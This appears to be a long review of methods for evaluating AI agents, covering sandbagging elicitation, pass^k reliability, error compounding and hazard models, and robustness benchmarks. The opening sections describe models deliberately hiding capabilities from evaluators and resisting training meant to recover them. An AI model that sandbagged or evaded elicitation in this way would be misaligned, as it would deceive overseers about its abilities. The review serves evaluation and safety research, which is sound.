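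In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) studied four larger models that were told to answer badly. They examined attention heads, the components that move information between parts of the text. They linked heads whose outputs varied together across 400 questions, then divided the heads into closely linked groups. When the models sandbagged, heads had fewer links within their own groups. The drop was small (0.3 to 1.7 percentage points), but it appeared in all 16 combinations of four models and four grouping methods. Rewording the honest prompt changed the figure by at most 0.24 points.

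Niyigaba and colleagues then switched off the heads that had lost the most links. In all 16 combinations, this recovered more of the hidden ability than switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads did on average. The models' accuracy when answering honestly fell by at most 1.25 points. The amount of ability recovered varied by model.

Both experiments need a recording of the same model trying its best, which an evaluator may not have. Tan and colleagues could make one because they had the passwords, and Niyigaba and colleagues could make one by instructing their models to be honest. A model that sandbagged for its own reasons might ignore such an instruction. Tan and colleagues found that the second method hardly depended on the exact password, which may help an evaluator who can only guess. But both experiments used multiple-choice questions, and neither shows that the methods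 would work over the many steps of an agent's run.

### When fine-tuning can set an upper bound

If fine-tuning recovers hidden abilities so well, a model that still fails afterwards may lack the ability. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sets out the assumptions this conclusion depends on. It separates two dangers that evaluators often treat together. People might get better performance from the model than the evaluators did, or the model itself might perform better in real use than in the test.

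For the first danger, the evaluators stand in for the attackers, so the relative skill and labour of the two sides matters. A hundred full-time contractors probably outmatch all the lone terrorists who might use a model, but they do not outmatch all the researchers who will publish better scaffolds in the coming years. A developer can address this by repeating the tests as methods improve, provided it still controls the model.

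An evaluator can argue that sandbagging is unlikely, for instance because the model cannot think of the strategy, or because its scores fit the trend from earlier models and it does not fail easy tasks while solving hard ones. When Redwood Research made this argument, it judged that models were barely capable of the necessary reasoning. That evidence has since weakened. In an experiment reported in *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026), leading models sometimes reasoned explicitly about holding back during training when they had enough information about the training.

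Otherwise, the evaluator has to show that fine-tuning would remove any sandbagging. One condition is that a model that sandbags on the test tasks also sandbags on the training tasks, so that training has something to correct. Redwood Research gives the example of ten dangerous tasks split at random, five for training and five for testing. If the model underperforms on only one task, that task has a 50% chance of being in the test set, in which case the model is never trained on it. Taylor and colleagues found the same weakness when they trained models on tasks where the models were already doing their best.

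A model that sandbags on only one or two tasks may look suspicious if it does well on similar ones. If it sandbags on many, ordinary training is more likely to remove the habit. Comparing scores across tasks is a weak check for unusual abilities, because evaluators don't know what score to expect. For example, nobody can say how good a model should be at deceiving a monitor that reads its internal activity.

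The training must also reward the model's best work. If a person writes the demonstrations, the model learns to perform as well as that person, who may be worse at the task or use a method that suits the model less well. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their score about eight times as often as people did, so an agent trained to imitate people's working habits might do worse than one that kept its own. The auditing game avoided this problem by using demonstrations from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1, which is impossible when the model being tested is the strongest in existence.

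Finally, the training has to change the behaviour it penalizes. Redwood Research lists several ways it might not. A handful of demonstrations may be too few. A model that underperforms very rarely may incur almost no penalty in training, although one success at a dangerous task could cause harm. Some abilities, such as learning over a month of continuous work, may emerge without direct training, and developers may then have no training method that brings them out.

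Another weakness of reinforcement learning is that it can only reward what the model tries. Jang and colleagues trained models to hold back selectively. These models resisted attempts to recover their abilities by reinforcement learning in agent tasks on biosecurity and AI research, while keeping their performance on related tasks. To address this, Redwood Research proposes that people suggest strategies, check that the model carries them out properly, and write a demonstration when it does suspiciously badly. This helps only if people know what a good strategy looks like.

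The best reply to these worries is that sandbagging should be easy to train away, because the model already has the ability and training only has to remove a decision not to use it. "Do not sandbag" is a simple rule, so a few examples should be enough, whatever caused the behaviour. Redwood Research compares this to removing a model's refusals, which also takes very little training. The auditing game strongly supports this reply, since one demonstration was enough even for models designed to fool investigators.

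This makes fine-tuning good evidence of an upper bound on a model's capability when evaluators can write a correct demonstration of the task they are worried about. It is much weaker evidence for tasks that only loosely resemble the training tasks, or that nobody knows how to do well. A safety margin can cover a small shortfall, such as when a model recovers 96% of its hidden performance, but not an ability that the training did not affect.

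Researchers have to know a model's full ability before they can lock it behind a password, so they can only test recovery up to a level they have already seen. Password-locked models therefore cannot show whether a search would find an ability that no one has ever got a model to use, because there would be no score for the model's full ability to compare with the result.

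## Consistency over repeated runs and long tasks

One success is enough to show that an agent can do a task. A company that gives an agent the same kind of job every day also needs to know how often the agent will succeed again, which a test with one run per task can't measure.

### Two agents with the same score

Suppose agent A always solves 80 of 100 tasks and never solves the other 20, while agent B has an 80% chance of solving each task on each run. With one run per task, A scores 80% and B scores about 80%. Adding more tasks of the same kind doesn't separate them, but running each task twice does, because A passes the same 80 tasks again while B passes only about 64 both times.

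Two measures extend this idea to k runs. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k runs succeed. Testers average both over the tasks. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p and its runs are independent, then for that task

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ.

At k = 8, agent A scores 80% on both measures. Agent B scores almost 100% on pass@8 but only 0.8⁸, or about 17%, on pass^8.

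Real agents fall between A and B. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes GPT-5's results on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, close to the model's 50% time horizon. With six runs planned per task, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Estimating pass^k from a few runs

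A tester doesn't know p and has to estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs. Suppose c of n runs at a task succeed. The tester can pick a group of k runs in C(n,k) ways, where C(n,k) = n!/(k!(n − k)!), and C(c,k) of those groups contain only successes. Yao and colleagues therefore estimate pass^k for the task as

C(c,k) / C(n,k).

Each group contains only successes with probability pᵏ, so the expected share of such groups is also pᵏ. Overlap between groups doesn't change this average, so the estimator is unbiased. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) uses the same reasoning to get its pass@k estimator, 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k).

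Suppose an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs at one task, and the tester wants to estimate pass^8. There are 45 ways to choose eight runs out of ten, and only one includes neither failure, so the estimate is 1/45, or 2.2%. Raising the observed success rate to the eighth power gives 16.8% instead.

The second method treats 80% as the agent's true success rate, but an observed rate depends partly on luck, and the eighth power magnifies good luck more than bad. If the true rate is 80% and the tester repeats the ten-run experiment many times, this method will average 28.7%. The unbiased estimator will average the correct 16.8%, but a single estimate is rarely close to that. The estimator gives 100% after ten successes, 20% after nine, 2.2% after eight and zero after seven or fewer.

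Ten runs are too few to estimate pass^8 for a single task. Even ten successes in a row are weak evidence of a high pass^8. An agent with a 74% success rate has a true pass^8 of only 9%, but it will succeed in all ten runs about one time in 20. Over hundreds of tasks the errors largely cancel out, so a benchmark's average can be reliable even when the estimates for its individual tasks are not.

### What repeated runs have found

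GPT-4o fell between the two extremes on τ-bench's retail tasks in 2024, dropping from 61% to about 25%. An agent like A would have stayed at 61%, and one like B would have dropped to 2%. Yao and colleagues had set the agent's own randomness to its minimum, so much of the variation probably came from the simulated customer's wording.

Newer models still solve far more tasks at least once than they solve consistently. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) runs each of 507 business tasks 20 times, including changing bookings, updating insurance claims and granting employees access to software. The grader checks the final state of the company's records. *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 45 audit workpapers to complete, with eight runs each. *E-Bench* (2026) tests multi-step tool use in software products, and *scBench-Long* (2026) has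 21 long analyses of single-cell biology data.

| Tasks | Model | k | Average run | At least one of k | All k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business requests | Claude Opus 5 | 20 | 66.5% | 79% | 47.5% |
| Business requests | Kimi-K3 | 20 | 57.4% | 94% | 17.6% |
| Business requests | Qwen3.8-27B | 20 | 51.7% | 89% | 10.9% |
| Audit workpapers | GPT-5.6 Sol | 8 | 44.2% | 64% | 18% |
| Audit workpapers | GPT-6 Astra | 8 | 43.6% | 76% | 13% |
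| Product software | Kimi-K3 | 3 | 73.8% | 87.6% | 58.8% |
| Biology analyses | Claude Opus 4.8 | 3 | 25.4% | 38% | 10% |

Opus 5 resembles agent A. It solved 241 of the business tasks in all 20 runs and 106 in none, with mixed results on the other 160. If it had the same 66.5% chance of success on every task, it would have solved almost none of them in all 20 runs. Kimi-K3 resembles agent B, with mixed results on about three quarters of the tasks. It solved at least 70 of the 106 tasks that Opus 5 never solved, so most of those tasks were possible.

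The two OpenAI models in the audit test have nearly the same average, but Astra has a higher pass@8 and a lower pass^8. The difference in pass^8 is only two workpapers out of 45, which could easily be chance. The best model in that test, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 69% on an average run but 44% when all eight runs had to succeed.

Inconsistency also appears on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) groups 544 simple prompts into families of four and tests the models directly, not as agents. The best 12 models succeeded at least once in nearly every family. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest score, 92.4%, on the strictest measure, which requires success on every prompt in a family. Claude Opus 5.5 was only 6.6 points behind Astra on an average run but 29.4 points behind on this measure. Refusals may account for part of that gap, since they were the main reason Opus also trailed the smaller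 Claude Sonnet 5.5.

### When one success is enough

Pass@k is the right measure when someone can recognise a correct result and failed attempts do little harm. A mathematician with a proof checker, for example, can let an agent try 20 times and keep a proof that passes. On tasks like those in the business test, Kimi-K3 would be a better choice than Opus 5 for users who can check results and tolerate failures, because it solves more of the tasks over repeated attempts.

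Without a reliable checker, pass@k is only an upper limit on what the user gets. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) reports the best of several answers to questions about laboratory protocols, on the grounds that a scientist can compare them before acting. But the scientist benefits only if they can tell which answer is best. The choice of k also affects the ranking there, since GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 were level with one attempt but Kimi K3 was ahead with ten.

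In customer service, a failed attempt may already have cancelled the wrong order, so a later success doesn't make up for it. Opus 5 is the better choice for this work on both the average and pass^20. Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k for work like this, but it doesn't replace the average. If a thousand customers make a thousand different requests, agents A and B will both fail about 200 of them. A's failures are predictable, so once the company knows which kinds of request A can't handle, it can send those to a person and leave the rest to A. B could fail on any request, so someone has to check all of its work.

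Safety assessors need to consider how many attempts an attacker would get. Someone who can attack a copy of a system in private may need only one success in a hundred attempts, which makes pass@100 the relevant number. If an attacker would be caught after one failure, the success rate on a single run matters instead.

### How errors add up over a long task

Small error rates can make a long task likely to fail. If a task has 100 steps, each step succeeds 99% of the time, and the agent can't repair any error, the task succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For the task to succeed 90% of the time, each step would have to succeed 99.9% of the time.

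This calculation changes if the agent can recover from its errors. Suppose it notices and fixes nine out of ten of them before they do any damage. Only one step in 1,000 then causes a lasting failure, so the whole task succeeds about 90% of the time, even though the agent makes as many mistakes as before. A coding agent can often catch its errors by running its tests, but an agent that has sent money to the wrong account may not be able to get it back.

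In the audit test, Huang and colleagues gave ten models completed workpapers that might contain errors and asked them to correct any they found. Opus 5.5 raised the number of fully correct workpapers from 13 to 28 out of 45. But reviewing made some workpapers worse.

In the business test, agents often didn't recover when a step went wrong. Li and colleagues classified 96% of Opus 5's failed runs as failures to recover from a tool error, an unsuccessful lookup or an unmet precondition, with the agent sometimes carrying on as if the action had worked. They based this classification on visible signs in the transcripts, so some of these runs may have failed for another reason.

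The compounding formula can also predict the overall pass rate well when its assumption of independent errors is false. The audit workpapers have about ten graded checks each, and Opus 5.5 passed 95.8% of the checks on average. If errors were independent, it would pass all ten checks 0.958¹⁰, or 65%, of the time, which is close to the actual 69%. But it would then get a workpaper right in all eight runs only about 3% of the time, and it did so for 44% of them. Most of its errors must therefore recur on the same workpapers.

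### The half-life model

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the idea of compounding errors to METR's time horizons. Ord, a researcher at Oxford, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in the time a skilled person would need. This chance is called the hazard rate. With a constant hazard, the probability of completing a task of length t is

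P(t) = 0.5^(t/h),

where h is the 50% time horizon. Success then falls with task length in the same way that a radioactive material decays, and h is the agent's half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-day job has a 25% chance of finishing a two-day job.

The model also predicts horizons at other success rates. Setting P(t) to 0.8 gives t = h × ln 0.8/ln 0.5 = 0.322h, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. METR measured a 50% horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from which the model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR's measured 80% horizon was 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough, given the noise in the data.

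Across METR's models, however, the departures from a constant hazard rate go in the same direction. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, whereas a constant hazard rate predicts a factor of 3.1. Both horizons were doubling about every 205 days, so the 80% horizon lagged the other by roughly 14 to 17 months.

Ord had noticed a bigger mismatch for people. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours and still more than 20% of the time at 12 hours. With a constant hazard, their success rate at 12 hours would have been 0.4%. (Ord's paper gives 6.25% because it halves the success rate each time the task length doubles, instead of squaring the rate.) People may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, but the mismatch may also arise because the data mix people of different ability.

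In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard change as a task goes on:

P(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^κ).

Here λ sets the time scale and κ sets the shape. The hazard is constant if κ is 1 and falls with time if κ is below 1. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. This convinced Ord to withdraw the constant-hazard hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

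The difference matters most when a user needs high reliability. The two models predict the following horizons for an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours.

| Success rate required | Constant hazard | Weibull with κ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 39 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 90% | 18 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 99% | 1.7 minutes | 6 seconds |

According to Ord, METR's curve fits the data about as well as Hamilton's but gives a 99% horizon around 20 times longer. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain. METR doesn't report them because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. METR also considers its estimates above 16 hours unreliable, which makes the shape of the curve hard to test on the strongest agents.

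### Whether agents become safer as a task goes on

Hamilton and Ord read the falling curve as a sign that an agent is less likely to fail later in a task than at the start. The data don't establish this, because each point on the curve comes from different tasks. Suppose half the tasks at each length are easy, with a half-life of eight hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes. The agent will succeed on 58% of one-hour tasks. If all tasks shared one constant hazard, it would succeed on 0.58², or 34%, of two-hour tasks. Its success rate is instead 45%, because most two-hour successes come from easy tasks. The overall hazard appears to fall even though it is constant within every task. Ord had described this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper.

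Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's type of curve cannot rule out a hazard that rises during a task. Repeated runs provide more information. If the hazard is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed twice at a one-hour task as once at a two-hour task of the same kind. If the second hour is riskier than the first, two short successes are more likely than one long one, because the short runs only cover the first hour.

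By the same logic, requiring four successes in a row should make the 50% horizon four times shorter. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which the horizon became only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. That suggests that the hazard rises during a task, the opposite of what Hamilton and Ord concluded.

Zhao's analysis of the same data found no sign of a falling hazard and some evidence of a rising one. The result depends heavily on which tasks are included. In METR's newer data, nine of the ten leading models showed a rising hazard in the main analysis, but none did when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on.

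All of these readings also depend on the assumption that the first hour of a two-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested this kind of assumption with chains of simple arithmetic, in which each step uses the previous answer. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in only 573 when the same chain continued to 48 steps. Most of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop on longer chains.

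These were not agent tasks, so the size of the effect may differ for an agent repairing software. But the experiment shows that a model's error rate on a step can depend on how much work surrounds it, which neither 0.99¹⁰⁰ nor the half-life model allows for. Zhao recommends that benchmarks record whether each run is still correct at fixed points, and use tasks whose early steps match those of shorter tasks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), from Princeton, uses τ-bench's long conversations to study how errors accumulate.

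Zhao also gave Qwen3-8B the correct answer to step 24 and set steps 25 to 48 as a new task. The model's error rate fell back to its level on short chains. Dividing a long job into parts may therefore help, if someone can check each part before the agent starts the next.

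## Robustness to faults, altered environments and reworded instructions

Repeated runs under identical conditions show how much an agent's performance varies. In real use, a customer may phrase the same request differently, a database may return its fields in a new order, or a search service may go down for a minute. An agent is robust if its performance stays about the same under changes like these, which don't alter the task.

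### Three kinds of change

A tool fault is a failure, such as a timeout or a garbled reply, in something the agent relies on. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, the Princeton study, describes a research assistant whose search fails with a "service unavailable" error. A robust agent waits and tries again or switches to another search engine, and reports any source that was unavailable. A fragile agent may conclude that there are no results, give up, or invent the missing content.

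An altered environment presents the same information in a different form. In one of the study's examples, a flight record's field `scheduled_departure_time_est`, with the value `14:00:00`, becomes `scheduledDepartureTimeEst`, with the value `2:00 PM`. The record also moves inside a wrapper that has its own `status` field, so the agent has to tell the request's status from the flight's.

The third kind of change is a reworded instruction. An agent that understands "cancel my subscription" should also understand "end my plan".

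Deliberate attack is a separate problem. Faults and rewordings occur regardless of an agent's weaknesses, so a tester can sample them and report an average. An attacker searches for one message that works, perhaps hidden in a web page, and then reuses it. An agent that handles 99 out of 100 rewordings is robust in ordinary use, but an attacker needs only the one that fails. The Princeton study does not cover attacks. Princeton University's *RFC AI Agent Security*, by the same researchers, stresses that agents are unreliable "even without adversaries".

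### Who decides that the task is the same

The designer of the test decides whether an altered version still sets the same task, and some cases are easier to judge than others. When the Princeton researchers renamed the inputs to τ-bench's tools, their software translated the new names back before running each command, so the underlying task could not have changed.

An agent's response to a fault is harder to judge. If the refund tool remains unavailable, no agent can issue the refund, and the right response is to tell the customer. A grader that looks for the refund in the database will fail an agent that responds this way.

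Rewording an instruction involves interpreting it, which can change the task. In the Princeton study, GPT-4o wrote the rewordings and was told to keep all of the original information. One original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located. A published rewording asks for the population of Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify the country or its capital. In another example, from a stronger setting than the one behind the main results, a customer's "3 checked bags" become "a few bags with me", and an agent could reasonably ask whether those bags will be checked. Scores may therefore fall because a rewording made the request less clear, or rise because it made the request easier.

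### The Princeton study

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* borrows its approach from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures are dangerous. It splits reliability into four dimensions and measures them with twelve metrics.

| Dimension | Metrics | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome, types of action, order of actions, resources | Whether repeated runs end the same way, take similar steps and cost similar amounts |
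| Robustness | Faults, environment, wording | How much accuracy the agent keeps under each kind of change |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results |
| Safety | Compliance, harm severity | How often the agent breaks rules, and how badly |

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 GAIA questions and the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that an earlier audit had found free of errors. They used one scaffold for each benchmark. Every agent attempted each task five times under normal conditions, then faced injected faults, altered formats and five rewordings of each task. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o read the transcripts and judged whether the agent had broken any rules.

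For each kind of change, the robustness score is

R = min(accuracy with the change / accuracy without it, 1).

Outcome consistency is the average over tasks of

(2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of a task's runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three do.

The preprint used a different formula, which gave a score of zero to every task with mixed results. The score was one minus the ratio of the estimated variance to the largest value the variance could take, but the estimate was always too large by a factor of K/(K − 1), where K is the number of runs. With five runs the ratio was 1.25, and the software raised the resulting negative score to zero. Four readers independently noticed the mistake. The final paper corrects it, and Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains the correction.

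The researchers also fixed their GAIA scaffold. Before the fix, the agent could open a file that contained the right answer and visit websites that host copies of the answers. It also failed every task with a spreadsheet, because the scaffold lacked software to read it.

### Results by dimension

Most agents coped well with faults and altered formats. Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA gives 14 of the 15 agents a fault score of at least 0.95 and the other 0.62. Every agent scored at least 0.91 when formats changed. Agents handled reworded instructions less well, with scores from 0.66 to 1.00 and an average of 0.82.

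Rewording did less damage on τ-bench than on GAIA, at least to the leading models. The researchers think this is because the airline's tools allow only a few sensible courses of action, so a slight misreading does little harm. On GAIA, an agent that reads the question differently may start a different web search. Another possible explanation is that models memorised some GAIA answers together with the original wording, since the questions and answers are online. Rewording would then remove an unfair advantage, and the drop would partly measure contamination.

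Outcome consistency was low for many agents. Agents tended to choose the same types of action from run to run but in a different order. Their costs also varied, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The comparison between models is not quite fair, because the researchers minimized randomness where they could, and reasoning models do not offer that setting.

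Predictability improved in one respect, as newer models were better calibrated, Anthropic's in particular. Calibration is how closely an agent's confidence matches its actual success rate. Discrimination, which means giving higher confidence to runs that succeed than to runs that fail, generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, and some of the newest models got worse at it. An agent that gives 70% confidence to every task and succeeds on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help a user decide which answers to check.

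Newer models broke fewer rules. On τ-bench, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

The study's main finding is that reliability improved much more slowly than accuracy over 24 months, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. GPT-5.5's reliability also differs between the two benchmarks. Princeton University's *Agent* page for the model lists overall scores of 0.79 and 0.89, and its accuracy figures show that the lower score is for GAIA.

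### What the metrics reward

A ratio doesn't show how accurate an agent was to begin with. An agent that solves 10% of tasks both with and without the change scores 1, while one that falls from 90% to 81% scores 0.9, even though it still solves eight times as many. The GAIA results have the same problem. The third column below multiplies each agent's accuracy by its rewording score.

| Accuracy | Rewording score | Accuracy after rewording | Outcome consistency | Overall reliability |
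|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73.3% | 0.96 | 70% | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 68.5% | 0.77 | 53% | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| 62.8% (GPT-5.5) | 0.91 | 57% | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| 25.7% | 0.82 | 21% | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 12.9% | 0.66 | 9% | 0.84 | 0.69 |

The agent in the second row has the highest overall reliability of all 15 on GAIA, yet its accuracy falls by about 16 percentage points when the instructions are reworded. The agent in the last row has the worst rewording score but loses only four points, because its accuracy was already low. A buyer needs to see the accuracy before and after rewording as well as the ratio.

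Capping the score at 1 hides improvements, and the score can also hide losses that are offset by gains. Suppose an agent solves 50 of 100 tasks, and after a change it solves ten new ones but fails ten it used to solve. Its score is still 1, although a customer who needs one of the ten lost tasks is worse off. Counting how many of the original 50 tasks the agent still solves would reveal these losses, provided the tester also repeats the original test to see how many the agent loses by chance.

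Outcome consistency has a related weakness. The agent with 12.9% accuracy ties for the best consistency score on GAIA, because failing every time counts as perfectly consistent. The researchers intend this, because predictable failures are easier to manage than random ones. Pass^k, by contrast, gives no credit for a task the agent always fails.

But they also describe their metrics as independent of accuracy, and this one depends on it. An agent gets the lowest possible score for its accuracy when it has the same chance of success on every task. With five runs per task, that minimum averages about 0.64 at the weak agent's accuracy of 12.9%, which is above GPT-5.5's actual score of 0.60. At GPT-5.5's accuracy of 62.8%, the minimum is only about 0.25. Measured as a share of the distance from its minimum to 1, the weak agent's score is a little over half and GPT-5.5's is a little under half,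 so most of the difference between them disappears.

This also affects the main finding. The floor falls as accuracy rises from near zero to 50%, so a model could become more accurate in that range without any gain in measured consistency. The falling floor may also help explain why smaller models look so consistent. The finding could still be right, but testing it properly would require comparing agents with similar accuracy or correcting for the floor.

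The predictability score has the same feature. It uses only the Brier score, which is one minus the average squared gap between the agent's confidence and the result, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure. An agent that failed every task, always gave its confidence as 0, and took the same steps at the same cost each time would score a perfect 1 for both consistency and predictability. Its robustness would be undefined because the formula would divide by zero.

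### Weights, criticism and replies

The overall score is the plain average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Consistency and robustness are each the average of three parts. The agent's rating of its own confidence therefore makes up a third of the overall score, while outcome consistency and robustness to rewording make up a ninth each. The ranking of agents depends on these weights. On GAIA, the agent with 68.5% accuracy scores 0.85 overall and the one with 73.3% scores 0.84, but if robustness counted double, the first would score 0.87 and the second 0.88.

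The researchers keep safety out of the average because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% would still score well. Their separate safety score has the same problem. They multiply the share of runs with a violation by the average severity of those violations and subtract the result from one, so this agent would get 0.99. They also advise treating any decline in safety as a hard constraint, which makes more sense than relying on the score.

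A reviewer of the preprint on PREreview, a site where researchers comment on papers, praised the study but criticised the equal weights. A bank, for example, cares far more about rule-breaking than about uneven costs, and the reviewer wanted guidance on choosing weights for such cases. The reviewer also suspected that some metrics overlap and so count the same property twice in the overall score. Other objections were to using self-reported confidence and an AI judge whose accuracy is uncertain.

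The review includes no reply from the researchers, but the final paper covers most of these points. It advises users to choose their own weights and look at the individual metrics they care about. It acknowledges that the AI judge is a weakness and proposes human checks. It defends self-reported confidence as the only method available to ordinary users of leading models, who can't see a model's internal activity. But users could also run a task several times and see how often the answers agree, so self-reporting is better described as the cheapest method. The paper does not test whether the metrics overlap. On GAIA, accuracy and the Brier score have a correlation of about 0.77 across the 15 agents, which suggests that the overall score partly repeats what accuracy already shows.

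The paper also answers two broader objections. The first is that a good enough model would be reliable anyway, so there is no need to measure reliability separately. The researchers agree that this is true of a perfect agent, but point out that current agents are far from perfect, and that two agents with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways. The second is that reliability is sometimes unwelcome. For example, a brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would be highly consistent but not very useful. The researchers reply that users can leave out any metric that conflicts with their purpose.

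### Recovery after a disturbance

A disturbance early in a long task can do more damage than the same disturbance near the end. Suppose a customer wants the cheapest flight on Friday, and a fault cuts off the search results before the cheapest one. The agent offers a more expensive flight, the customer accepts, and the agent charges the card and sends the confirmation. Every later step works as it should, so nothing prompts the agent to look again. The mistake also stays in the history that the scaffold sends to the model at each step. If the fault had instead hit the confirmation email, the agent could have resent it.

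A score for the whole test shows little about recovery if few runs meet a fault. The pseudocode in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* triggers a fault on 20% of tool calls, but the software then retries the call up to three times before the agent sees anything. These retries succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. A fault therefore reaches the agent on only

0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1%

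of calls. An agent that makes ten calls will meet at least one fault in about 19% of its runs.

Let e be the share of otherwise successful runs that meet a fault, and q the share of those that still succeed. Then

R = 1 − e(1 − q).

With e at 19%, an agent that never recovered from a fault would still score 0.81, and one that recovered half the time would score about 0.9. A score of 1.00 suggests that the agent usually recovers, but it gives only a rough estimate of how often, because a chance error of 0.03 in R becomes an error of about 16 percentage points in q. Reporting q directly, from the runs in which a fault occurred, would be more informative.

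The kind of fault matters too. In the Princeton study, 90% of the faults were timeouts, server errors, rate limits or network failures, all of which produce an explicit error. Incomplete or empty replies, like the shortened list of flights, made up only 7%, so an agent would encounter one about every 700 calls, too few to show how well it handles them.

Repeating a request can get past a timeout, but it doesn't help if the request was wrong to begin with. This may explain why agents seemed so much worse at recovering in Li and colleagues' business tasks, where the setbacks included failed lookups and unmet conditions as well as tool errors.

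To measure how well an agent recovers, a tester could save a copy of the environment partway through a task and inject the same fault at an early step in some runs and a late step in others. The tester could then record the success rate after each fault, the extra steps the agent took, and any damage it left behind. The Princeton researchers list accumulating errors and returning to an earlier saved state as open research problems.

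### When the agent gets more tools

Companies keep adding to the scaffolds of agents already in use. A new tool should not stop an agent from doing a task it could do before, since everything the task needs is still there. *EvoHarnessBench* (Ke, Patil and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 802 tasks from two existing benchmarks. EnterpriseOps-Gym simulates office systems, and Agents' Last Exam covers a wide range of professional software.

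Ke and colleagues released tools in three to six stages, starting with the ones that the most tasks required. Each task entered the test at the first stage that had all the tools it needed, then stayed in for every later stage. At each stage, an agent with no memory of earlier stages attempted all the tasks added so far. They ran the same experiment with skills, which are written procedures the agent can look up, and with helper agents, each responsible for one kind of record or file. In the helper test, the main agent had no tools of its own and had to delegate everything.

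With GPT-5 in a ReAct scaffold, the agent passed 26.0% of the office tasks when it had only the tools each task required, and 30.2% when it had the full catalogue. It also used almost three times as many tokens with the full catalogue. Its robustness score under the Princeton formula would be 1, the maximum.

However, agents did lose the ability to do some tasks from earlier stages, which Ke and colleagues call "harness-induced forgetting". Adding helpers caused by far the largest drops. Performance on earlier tasks fell by at most 5.3% in relative terms with more tools, 4.0% with more skills and 34.7% with more helpers. An overview chart in the same paper gives larger drops of 12.1%, 13.8% and 46.4%, possibly because it includes other agents.

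The 34.7% drop comes from Agents' Last Exam, where the main agent was OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5. With all helpers available, it passed only 4.2% of 63 tasks, or fewer than three, so one or two tasks could change the percentage a great deal. On the office tasks, the pass rate was slightly higher with all helpers than with only the required ones, but the difference was well within the margin of error. The experiment is decent evidence that extra helpers can disrupt an agent, but it doesn't show how large the effect usually is.

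Extra skills had little effect on agents built on GPT-5 because the agents looked up almost none of the skills on offer, not because they were robust.

On the office tasks, Ke and colleagues found that the main problem was that the agent stopped calling helpers it had used successfully before. Wasting effort on new, irrelevant helpers was less common. The agent's choice of helpers changed by 25% on the tasks it lost, compared with 13% on the tasks it kept. This fits the idea that a longer list disrupts a working routine. But agents are inconsistent even when nothing changes, and a failed run will often have skipped a necessary step. Some of the lost tasks and changes in delegation would therefore probably have appeared with the old list too.

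Letting the agent keep notes from earlier tasks helped in one setting. With the full set of tools, the best method raised the pass rate on the office tasks from 30.2% to 38.6%, but on Agents' Last Exam the same method scored 10.1%, compared with 12.2% without it. Notes can also go out of date. Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* page states that the experiments add capabilities but never remove any. A company that replaces its booking system will also retire the old tools, and an agent whose notes still recommend them would face a harder test than any in the benchmark.

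## Comparing agents that run in different scaffolds

Suppose model X scores 70% in its maker's scaffold and model Y scores 65% in a different one. If the tests were otherwise the same and the gap is larger than chance would produce, X with its scaffold is a better agent than Y with its scaffold. The scores don't show which model is better, because Y might have scored 75% in X's scaffold.

### Three designs

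A tester can run every model in the same scaffold, as Scale AI does for SWE-bench Pro. Differences in score then come from the models, from chance, or from how well each model suits the scaffold. The usual objection is that the scaffold may favour one model, for example because its tools resemble those the model trained with.

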